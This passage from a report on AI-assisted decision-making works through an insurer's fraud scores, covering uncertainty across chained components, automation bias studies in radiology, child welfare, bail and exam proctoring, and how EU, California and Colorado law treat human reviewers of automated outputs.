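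The last component's confidence can also be misleading. Suppose two customers share a name, and the second component picks a policy with only 60% confidence. It passes on the policy number without the 60%. The fifth component then reports 95% confidence that the claim satisfies that policy's terms. If a wrong policy leads to a wrong payment, the chance of a correct result is only about 57% (0.60 × 0.95).

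*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, describes two of the methods researchers have proposed for carrying uncertainty through a chain. SAUP (2024) estimates the uncertainty at every step and gives more weight to the steps that matter most in context. *UProp* (2025) separates the uncertainty that arises at a step from the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps. In the example, the fifth component has little uncertainty of its own but inherits a lot from the choice of policy.

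*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that SAUP improved AUROC by up to 20% over methods that look only at the last step. AUROC is how often a method ranks a failed run as more uncertain than a successful one, so 50% is no better than guessing. A better ranking would help the insurer decide which claims to send to a handler, but it doesn't show whether a given claim is, say, 57% likely to be right, which a threshold based on costs requires.

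SAUP and UProp also need several runs of the same task, the model's token probabilities, or past runs with known outcomes. According to the 2026 paper, companies that use a model through another company's service typically don't have access to these. Running the model several times is usually possible, but it multiplies the cost of every claim.

Another method requires no extra calls to the model. Each component writes its confidence, with a short explanation, into the record that the next one reads. The second component might write "60% sure: two customers have this name", and the fifth could respond by asking for the customer's date of birth. But writing down a badly calibrated confidence doesn't correct it, and a component that summarises the record may leave the warning out. If the chain ends with an ordinary payment program that reads only "pay" or "refuse", the warning has no effect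 even if every component passed it along.

For now, the insurer would do better to check confidence at the steps where mistakes do the most harm than to depend on a single number at the end of the chain. If confidence at one of those steps falls below a set minimum, the claim could stop there for a handler to review. A handler can tell two customers with the same name apart in a few seconds, while an investigator who finds the mistake after payment may need hours to correct it.

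### Who set the rule?

An insurer knows who decided when a handler refuses a claim, but if one program flags the claim and another sends the refusal letter, everyone involved can plausibly say that someone else decided. The fraud team only supplied a flag, the engineer who connected the programs only followed a specification, and the operations manager only approved a project to reduce the backlog.

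Whoever turned "flagged" into "refuse" decided roughly 93 claims a day in advance, without seeing any of them, and needs to know that this was their decision. The insurer could keep a register of every rule that lets a program act on an output, with the approver's name, the date, the model version and the evidence for the threshold. The payment program could then reject any rule without a named owner and store the rule's number with each refusal. A customer who complains would reach someone with the power to change the rule, instead of a handler who can only read out the score.

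Sometimes it's hard to name the rule's owner. If an engineer leaves a threshold blank, the supplier's default becomes the rule, although the supplier knows nothing about the insurer's customers. The best candidate is then whoever approved the program with the threshold blank. If the consumer is a machine-learning model, nobody wrote the rule, so the owner has to be the person who allowed the model to act. Hartmann and colleagues point out that some newer moderation models take their definition of harmful content from a written prompt, which gives the choice to whoever writes it. That may be a junior developer who edits a sentence without thinking of it as setting policy.

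A company that only supplies a score may also have to answer for the result, along with an owner inside the insurer. In the SCHUFA case, covered in a later section, a European court considered when such a company counts as having made the decision.

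## Do people decide, or do they follow the output?

An insurer can have a handler approve every claim decision and still leave most of the decisions to the program. Suppose the program labels each claim "honest" or "fraudulent" and is wrong about 10% of them, while handlers reverse 2% of its labels. Even if every reversal is correct, handlers approve four fifths of the program's mistakes. Reversing more labels doesn't prove good judgment, because handlers who reverse 10% of them may be reversing the wrong ones.

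### Following, missing and ignoring

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that result from it. A person makes an *error of commission* when she acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it. For example, she might refuse a claim that scored 90% although a garage bill in the file supports the customer's story. She makes an *error of omission* when she misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, a receipt might show that a customer bought his laptop the day after the supposed theft. If the program doesn't compare the dates, a handler who relies on its remarks may never open the receipt.

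Replacing a recommendation with a score or a remark may reduce errors of commission (acting on wrong output). It does less to reduce errors of omission (missing what the output leaves out), because the user still looks mainly at what the remarks mention.

The opposite failure is *algorithm aversion*, in which people ignore a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which people knowingly gave up accuracy to keep some control over the result. They note that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer, as when a pilot looks for a fault, while most research on aversion concerns forecasts, such as how well a student will do on a course, where everybody is sometimes wrong. Fraud checking is closer to diagnosis, because there is a fact to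 find about whether the customer staged the theft. But a handler who has seen the program flag a whole street of honest customers after a hailstorm may well start to ignore it.

### Measuring reliance

A simple way to measure automation bias is to count how often people give the same wrong answer as the system. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* used this measure in a simulation with trainee radiologists. The count can include trainees who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

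Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid the problem by starting from the person's own answer. They define her *reliance level* as how often she ends up with the AI's answer when her own was different:

γ = P(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ her own answer).

They then compare her results with those of an imaginary decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information. Suppose a handler's first judgment and the program's label disagree on 100 claims. Half of the claims depend on documents, and the program's label is correct on 45 of these 50. The other half depend on a phone call that isn't in the program's data, and its label is correct on only 15. Always following the program gives 60 correct decisions. The best policy is to follow it on the document claims and keep the handler's first judgment on the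 rest, which gives 45 + 35 = 80.

| What the handler does | Claims on which she follows the program | Correct decisions | Lost by following too often | Lost by following on the wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it on document claims only | 50 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows it | 100 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Follows it on all document claims and 40 phone claims | 90 | 64 | 16 | 0 |
| Follows it on 50 claims picked at random | 50 | 50 | 0 | 30 |

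Guo and colleagues call the loss from following too often or too rarely *reliance loss*, and the loss from following on the wrong cases *discrimination loss*. Let R be the best possible score (80), B the handler's actual score, and Rₘ the best score anyone could get while following the program as often as she does. Let Δ be the most that combining the two could add to the better of them alone, which is 80 − 60 = 20. Then

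reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / Δ and discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / Δ.

The two losses need different remedies. The handler who follows the program on 90 claims should be more sceptical of it. The handler who picks at random already follows it on the right number of claims. General scepticism would make her results worse, because the program is right more often than she is. She needs help recognising which claims depend on a phone call.

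Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law school questions from Bansal's experiment on explanations and found that people had followed the AI somewhat too often, but that this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In an experiment with fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even a perfect combination of the two would hardly have beaten the AI alone. People did better when the AI's answer came with an explanation or a statement of its accuracy, but they still did worse than the AI alone.

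These results depend on an estimate of the best possible score. The researchers' main method overstates it, because it treats the answer to each past case as something a person could have worked out. They repeated the analysis with a more cautious estimate and reached the same conclusions. An insurer that wants to use the method also faces the practical problem of recording what handlers think before they see the score.

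### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast images, and showed them a suggested rating for each that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
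|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists saw a suggestion for every image, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly without one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust a system that was then wrong 30% of the time. Still, gaps of 37 to 60 percentage points are very large, and they show that years of training don't prevent doctors from being swayed by wrong suggestions.

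*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes the missing comparison with unaided readings. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI's markings. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so this is weak evidence that experts can't be misled, especially given Dratsch's results.

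Both experiments support the FDA's concern about automation bias better than the 2004 article it cites does. Neither tested whether urgency makes the bias worse, the part of the FDA's argument that Cooley disputed.

### Call workers who overrode wrong scores

People sometimes do much better. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county will investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scores each call from 1 to 20, based on how likely the children are to be removed from their home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal was 18 or higher, the screen showed "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

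A fault then caused the program to read some facts about families as zero, so workers saw some wrong scores. Doing this to real families as an experiment would have been unethical, but the accident allowed the researchers to calculate the correct scores and compare them with what workers had done.

The workers did pay attention to the program. The county still investigated about 45% of calls, as many as it had staff for, but it investigated 71% of the calls that deserved the "mandatory" label, up from 58%.

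They still used their own judgment. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the one displayed, and about 30% of the others. Their suspicions were often justified. More than half of the underestimated calls they investigated led the county to offer services to the family, compared with 15% of the others they investigated.

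Workers were less successful when the displayed score was too high. They investigated 57% of the calls that the program had wrongly labelled "mandatory", not much below the 66% for all calls with that label. Overestimates below the highest scores made little difference to what workers did. People in this office were therefore much better at avoiding errors of omission than errors of commission. Some families were probably investigated only because their score was wrong.

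The workers may not have realised that any score was wrong. A worker who relied mainly on what the caller said would produce much the same pattern. Most of the errors were small, and "correct" means only what the program would have calculated without the fault.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several things helped. The workers heard the call, which the program had no access to. They could also check the county's records, which had the correct values for facts the program read as zero, and they had time to do it. They had learned to make these decisions before there was a score. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had the image and their own skill, but no separate record that would reveal a mistake by the AI.

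The researchers couldn't test which of these advantages mattered most. The program gave no explanations, and they can imagine explanations either helping or hurting. A list of inputs might have exposed the zeros, or it might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

They also ask whether people hired after the program arrived would do as well. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, cites a result from colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may explain the fall. But if AI was the cause, using a system every day can weaken the skill people need to correct it.

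### A judge with a risk score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether an arrested person can go home with just a signature or must first deposit bail money. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on a randomised trial in which the judge received a risk assessment for about half of 1,891 cases. The assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turns these scores into a recommendation.

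It is hard to tell whether the judge's decisions improved. If he releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible. If he demands bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, nobody ever finds out. Randomisation gets around this. The share of people who would behave well if released should be the same in both groups, so if more people are released and behave well in one group, that group must contain equally fewer unnecessary demands for bail. Therefore

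change in errors = change in P(released and misbehaved) − change in P(released and behaved).

For example, suppose that in 1,000 cases without the assessment, 160 released people misbehave and 590 behave well, and that in 1,000 cases with it, 150 misbehave and 600 behave well. The assessment has then prevented ten mistaken releases and ten unnecessary demands for bail, though no one can identify the people affected.

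In the actual trial, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when he hadn't seen it and 76% when he had. His error rate didn't change significantly. He demanded bail in about a quarter of cases either way, while the formula recommended it in more than a third. Always following the formula would have led to considerably more unnecessary bail demands, so he was right not to follow it much more often, though he wasn't noticeably good at choosing which recommendations to reject.

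The figures come from interim data for one county. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, also found little overall effect, but saw signs that the assessment made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. An output can therefore change who gets which decision while leaving the totals almost the same. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, concludes that such aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

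Judges may resist a system's output more than radiologists do because judges have to answer for their decisions in public. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that such accountability reduces automation bias. A claims handler whose decisions nobody outside the company sees has less protection from that bias.

### When a person and a system do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations analysed. The researchers expressed differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

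| Comparison | Difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

In an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people usually did better with the AI's help than without it, but the pair usually did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for several tasks, and its results varied with how good people were at the task. In classifying photos of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better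 at judging when to trust the AI.

Organisations are most likely to buy a system that outperforms their staff, and in those cases staff make the results less accurate. This is a problem for the usual argument that a person should check the system. Whether combining the two helps depends partly on what the combination is compared with. If an insurer has already decided that a person must make the decision, it should compare handlers who use the program with handlers who don't. On that comparison, people did clearly better on average with a system than without one.

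Whether the AI gave explanations or stated its confidence made no significant difference across the experiments, which fits the mixed results in earlier sections. Combinations of people and AI did worse on decisions (−0.27) than on creating content such as text or images (+0.19, not significantly different from zero). Vaccaro and colleagues think that giving the AI only the parts of a task it is better at might work better than having the person and the AI both make the whole decision. Only three of the experiments tried this, and their average result was positive but far from conclusive.

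The results varied greatly between experiments, and most of that variation remains unexplained. Nearly all the experiments predate the current generation of AI models. Better models probably outperform people on more tasks, and the losses occurred on tasks where the AI outperformed people.

### Language models and screening programmes

Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and found only one randomised trial of AI help with open-ended diagnosis, in which doctors work out what is wrong from a description of the patient. Doctors with access to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors seem to have left much of GPT-4's help unused, which looks more like a failure to take good advice than automation bias.

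Sánchez also describes a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy were still misled by wrong advice from a language model. Doctors can evidently trust AI too little as well as too much, and a general warning to trust it less, meant to correct the second mistake, would worsen the first. Neither trial involved real patients' care, and neither is much evidence about newer models, which make fewer errors, though those errors can be harder to spot.

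The results are better for narrower tasks. Sánchez reports that the MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists in the usual way. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading work by 44%. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

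MASAI compared whole screening programmes, so it can't show how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. But it is a useful corrective to Dratsch's experiment, because even if radiologists follow most wrong suggestions, patients can still be better off when wrong suggestions are rare and right ones reveal cancers people would have missed.

### Deciding before seeing the output

One remedy, called *cognitive forcing*, is to make people think before they can accept an output. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested it with 199 people in their 2021 paper *To Trust or to Think*. Some participants had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's recommendation, some saw it only if they asked, and some had to wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing a recommendation and an explanation. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs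 that reduced overreliance most, and those who generally enjoy thinking hard benefited more.

Fogliato and colleagues ran an experiment in which participants predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's recommendation along with the question, while others made a prediction first, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. They found no clear difference between the groups in accuracy or in either kind of error. Guo and colleagues, who reanalysed the experiment, caution that the best achievable scores differed between the groups, so the comparison may be less fair than it looks.

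The results may differ because committing to an answer helps only if the answer is likely to be right. People are poor at predicting arrests, so protecting their first guess from the AI's influence gains little. This fits the earlier experiment by Ma, Lei and colleagues, in which people did better when they had to decide first on cases where they were more likely than the AI to be right.

If a handler takes 20 seconds to record her first view of a claim, doing so for all 1,000 claims takes about five and a half hours a day. Doing it only for the 20 claims that score 90% takes less than seven minutes, but the program would have to hide which claims those are until she has answered. The insurer could also use the recorded views to calculate reliance loss and discrimination loss.

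### More time for each case

Workload is important, but the evidence on it is too thin for the insurer to work out how many claims a day are too many. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention studies in which time pressure and complicated tasks may have increased overreliance, and Sánchez notes that people become less vigilant when they are tired, interrupted or overloaded. The hotline workers who corrected wrong scores had time to open the records.

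Limiting every handler to 40 claims a day instead of 80 would be expensive, because the insurer would need 25 handlers instead of 13. Giving handlers extra time only for the claims they are inclined to refuse would cost much less.

### Planted errors and clearer instructions

Duolingo, best known for its language-learning app, also runs an online English exam that people use to apply to universities and for visas. An AI model flags test takers whose typing rhythm suggests they are copying a prepared text. A trained proctor then watches the video and decides whether to accept the flag.

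*Designing Human-AI Interaction for Critical Decision-Making in High-Stakes Testing* (2026), ZenML's summary of an engineer's talk, reports that Duolingo's proctors were accepting half of all false flags. Duolingo then changed its guidelines to emphasise that flags are preliminary and need independent evidence from the video. The share of false flags that proctors correctly rejected rose from 50% to 71%.

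In *When Machines Mislead* (2025), three Duolingo researchers, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, added fake flags to 170 finished exams in which neither the AI nor the proctors had found anything wrong. They then slipped these exams into the proctors' normal work. The test takers already had their certified results, so nobody could lose a score. The researchers ran the study in early 2025 and again that July, with different exams, after revising the guidelines in March.

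The revision changed what counted as evidence. The old guidelines listed "irregular typing patterns" among the signs of copying, which made it easy for proctors to treat the flag as its own confirmation. The new ones removed this item, added the presence of an outside resource such as notes, and instructed proctors not to apply the flag if they saw nothing suspicious. Given these changes, the improvement can't be credited to the word "preliminary".

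| Flags that proctors rejected | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fake flags, all test takers | 50% | 71% |
| Fake flags, American, Canadian and French test takers | 68% | 87% |
| Fake flags, Chinese test takers | 18% | 71% |
| Fake flags, Indian test takers | 40% | 58% |
| Genuine flags from the AI | 9% | 13% |

ZenML doesn't mention the last row. Proctors also rejected more of the flags that the AI had actually raised, and some of the test takers in those cases may have been cheating. Belzak and colleagues can't say how many, because they don't know which of the AI's flags were correct.

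Some invented numbers illustrate the possible trade-off. Suppose 200 of 10,000 test takers copy a text, and the AI flags 180 of them along with 98 (1%) of the 9,800 honest ones. If the rejection rates in the table apply to these two groups, the new guidelines save about 21 honest people from a false accusation and let about seven more cheaters through. That may well be a good trade-off when the exam result can determine whether someone gets a visa.

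The study has other limits. It compared two periods, so something besides the guidelines may have changed. Each national group had only 15 to 30 people. Proctors may also find real false alarms harder to reject than the fake flags. The researchers put the fake flags on exams that the AI had classified as normal, whereas a real false alarm usually involves someone who does type strangely.

Even so, planting errors is a good way to find out whether reviewers follow an output, and more organisations could do it. The insurer could add one settled claim with a wrong score to each handler's 80 daily claims. After ten weeks it would have 50 results per handler. If a handler caught 70% of the errors, her true rate would probably lie between about 57% and 83%, so the results would be more useful for judging the office as a whole than for deciding individual bonuses. Duolingo used planted errors only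 to measure its proctors' decisions, and the study didn't test whether reviewers become more careful when they know that some errors are planted.

### A human decider as cover for a bad system

Some legal scholars argue that putting a person nominally in charge of a decision can do harm. Ben Green's 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable. An agency that would never let a program refuse benefits by itself may buy the same program because a caseworker will sign each refusal. If a refusal turns out to be wrong, the agency and the supplier can both blame the caseworker.

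*Humans in the Loop*, a 2023 law review article by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, argues that policymakers often overlook the new problems that adding a person to a system creates. They assume the combination will have the strengths of both, but the person may, for example, have to take over at short notice from a machine she has stopped watching closely. She may also end up mainly as someone to blame.

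The claims office could easily work this way. Eight of the 20 customers whose claims score 90% are honest. If a handler has six minutes for each claim and has to justify every override to her manager, she will probably refuse most of these claims. Customers will be no better off than if the refusals were automatic, though the insurer's records will look better because they will show that a trained employee reviewed each claim.

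De-Arteaga's study is the best answer from practice to Green's criticism. The hotline workers limited the damage from faulty scores, whereas full automation would have acted on every one. A person who catches some mistakes is worth having, as long as the organisation doesn't accept a worse system because that person is there. Green's criticism is strongest where nobody has checked whether the person catches any mistakes.

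Another reply is that catching errors isn't the only reason to involve a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price list others, including explaining a decision, treating the people affected with dignity and slowing a process down. A handler who rings a customer, listens to him and explains a refusal does something valuable even if she never reverses one. But if that is her job, the insurer should say so and find another way to catch the program's mistakes.

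Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the system. He doesn't propose removing people. These requirements would rule out many systems that lack this evidence, including some that might be better than unaided officials. A small agency may also struggle to pay for the tests. But for an insurer that already has thousands of settled claims, a trial with planted errors would take only a few days of handlers' time.

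The same trial would help assign blame fairly. If only three in ten handlers catch a planted error in the six minutes they have, missing a similar error on a real claim is poor evidence of carelessness. Whoever decided that six minutes were enough is mainly responsible for the miss.

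## Whom does the law treat as the decision-maker?

Suppose the insurer buys its fraud scores from another company, and a handler refuses a claim that scored 90%. The supplier, the insurer and the handler could each say that someone else decided. Who counts as the decision-maker affects who has to explain the refusal to the customer and whether she can demand that a person look at it again. Laws in Europe and the United States differ on this, including on whether a human reviewer's involvement is decisive or matters very little.

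### A refused loan in Germany

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and provides the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but it refused to reveal which facts it had used or how much weight it gave each one, because it considered these trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the decisions.

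After the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, she went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. Her case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Wiesbaden court asked the EU's highest court whether producing a credit score was a decision of this kind.

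The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, answered on 7 December 2023 that it can be. The court went through three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court interpreted it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's computers produce the score from personal data, so this condition was met.
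3. The decision must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that when someone applies to a bank for a loan, too low a score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases".

Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision when a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it. The court looked at how SCHUFA made the score to judge whether the process was automated, and at what banks did with the score to judge its effect. A loan officer who signs every refusal changes neither. The score would fall outside Article 22 only if it didn't largely determine her decisions.

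The court didn't order anyone to lend OQ money, and it left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring. The Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts, because the German provision covers using a score, not producing one.

### The gap the court wanted to close

If the bank alone had made a decision, OQ could have asked the bank to explain it. But a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but it wouldn't have had to tell her, because on this view it hadn't decided anything. The Court of Justice of the European Union called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and warned that it would let companies circumvent Article 22. Any lender could have done so by moving its scoring to a separate firm.

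An insurer that runs its own fraud program has both the score and the information behind it, so this gap doesn't arise. The question then is whether the handler's refusal rests solely on automated processing. If handlers refuse nearly every claim that scores 90%, a customer could argue that the SCHUFA reasoning applies to the insurer's internal score. But the judgment involved three separate parties and doesn't settle whether the reasoning extends to an internal score.

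A contract term telling lenders not to rely on the score alone helps a credit agency only if lenders follow it, because the judgment depended on what banks did. Agencies object that their contracts include such a term, and they have a point, since an agency can't supervise a lender's staff and may have no way of knowing that a lender ignores the contract.

Suppose a credit agency sends 1,000 low scores to each of two lenders under the same contract terms. The first lender refuses 980 of the applicants. Staff at the second read payslips and bank statements, and refuse 600. The agency has probably made automated decisions about the first lender's applicants but probably not about the second's, although it did the same work for both.

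The court gave no percentage for "strongly", and a percentage alone wouldn't show whether a lender draws on the score. A third lender might refuse 900 of its 1,000 applicants after reading the same documents, and look at the score only afterwards. Its decisions would match the score more often than the second lender's, even though it didn't draw on the score to make them. An agency therefore needs to know how its customers reach their decisions as well as what they decide.

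### What the company has to explain

The Court of Justice ruled on the subject again on 27 February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied, clear enough for her to understand which of her data it had used and how. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be, as in the explanation that the laptop claim would have scored 8% with a police report number.

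The court also limited the trade-secret defence that SCHUFA had used against OQ. A company that considers the information a trade secret has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

The first ruling concerns who must explain a score, and the second what the explanation must contain. To comply with both, a supplier must be able to reconstruct old outputs. If the engineers delete version 4.2 of the fraud program when they move to 4.3, they may be unable to work out why a customer scored 90% last spring. They could store the main facts behind each score when the program produces it, but the insurer would then hold more personal data and have to protect it.

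### California's three-part test

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology, approved in September 2025, start from the reviewer. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For human involvement to count, a reviewer must

1. know how to interpret and use the output,
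2. review and analyse it along with other relevant information, and
3. have the authority to make or change the decision.

If a reviewer meets all three conditions, the technology falls outside these rules, however often she agrees with its output. Otherwise, the business must tell people beforehand that it uses the technology, give them information about it on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), one exception covers businesses that offer an appeal to a qualified person. Businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

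The rules apply to significant decisions about employment, housing, education, financial services and healthcare. Insurance claims aren't on that list, but a claims handler's work is a good illustration of the test. On the day in the calibration table, 200 claims scored above 5%. If the program flags all of them and one handler clears them in eight hours, she has 2.4 minutes for each flag, while a proper reading takes six minutes.

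She could meet the first condition after an hour's training on what a flag means and how often flagged claims turn out to be fraudulent.

The second condition is the hardest. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, which replies to public comments on the regulations, explains that analysing an output includes "devoting the necessary time and resources". An average of 2.4 minutes per flag is too short for her to read most of the files, but she can spend more time on some than on others. If 120 of the flags concern missing receipts that she can find in 30 seconds each, they take her an hour, and she has more than five minutes for each of the other 80. Her work might then meet the condition. If she instead reads 80 files carefully and refuses the other 120 claims unread, the insurer has arguably made those 120 decisions without human involvement.

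Whether she meets the third condition depends on the insurer's procedures. If she can approve a flagged claim herself, she has the authority. If she needs a supervisor's signature, the supervisor may be the only person who can change the decision, and he would then also have to meet the first two conditions. The case is harder if she formally has the authority but loses her bonus when she overrides more than ten flags a day. The three conditions don't mention this kind of pressure.

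The test drew criticism from both sides. Some commenters told the California Privacy Protection Agency that they preferred an earlier draft, which also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a decision. They feared that businesses would add a minimal human step to escape the rules, as they said businesses had done under a New York City law on hiring tools. They also asked for an explicit requirement that reviewers have enough time. The agency replied that its definition already covers time, and that a business can't exempt itself simply by certifying that a person is involved. This reply shows how the agency understands its rule, but the word "time" doesn't appear in the three conditions, so a company would have grounds to dispute that reading.

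Businesses complained that reviewing all "relevant" information could be impossible. Some suggested that a reviewer equipped to analyse outputs when appropriate shouldn't have to review every result. The agency kept the wording but agreed that a reviewer needn't analyse "all" information. For the handler, this probably means reading the garage bill already in the file, but not phoning every local garage.

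### Colorado's test of influence

Colorado's law can cover a system even if a qualified person reviews its output. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced the state's 2024 AI law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the General Assembly's official page about the bill, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, which means that the output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending.

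Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that Colorado's law has no general exception for human review. If a hiring manager understands a tool's score, studies each application and can choose whomever she likes, California's rules would not cover the tool, but Colorado's law still would if the score affected her choice.

However, the form of the output can matter. The law excludes tools that only summarise, organise or present information for a person to review, as long as they don't produce a score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. If the laptop claim were a job application, a program that put the documents in order would be exempt, and one that displayed "20%" probably wouldn't be. A remark such as "no police report number" is in between, because it reports a fact, but a program that picks out only the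 suspicious facts may influence the reader as much as a score does.

The insurer is probably outside most of the law. The bill excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, and it treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to a separate Colorado statute on their use of algorithms. Employers and banks have no such general exemption. They must tell people that they use the technology and, within 30 days of a decision against someone, explain the decision and the technology's role in it. If asked, they must also explain how to correct wrong data and offer "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable.

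Under the bill, the reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to change the decision. She must consider the available primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". She must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use, limitations, kinds of input and main factors, a list that resembles the FDA's criteria for medical software. But in Colorado, a person can request this review after a bad outcome, and it doesn't exempt the company from its other duties.

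A company can refuse the review if doing it would be commercially unreasonable. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, list factors such as the potential harm to the person, the cost of the review and whether qualified staff are available. A company that refuses must support its reasons with specific evidence.

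### When the person and the output agree

It is hard to establish whether an output influenced a decision if the person might have reached the same decision without it. According to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), Colorado's interim draft rules of 6 October 2026 addressed this by presuming that a tool's output had materially influenced a decision-maker if she saw it and her decision matched it. In one of the draft's examples, the presumption applied even to a manager who had interviewed every candidate for promotion and read their files, though the employer could try to prove otherwise.

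Speakers at a public hearing on 26 October disagreed about the presumption. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some wanted the test to be whether people had relied on the technology, and objected to treating the output alone as evidence of influence. Others supported the presumption.

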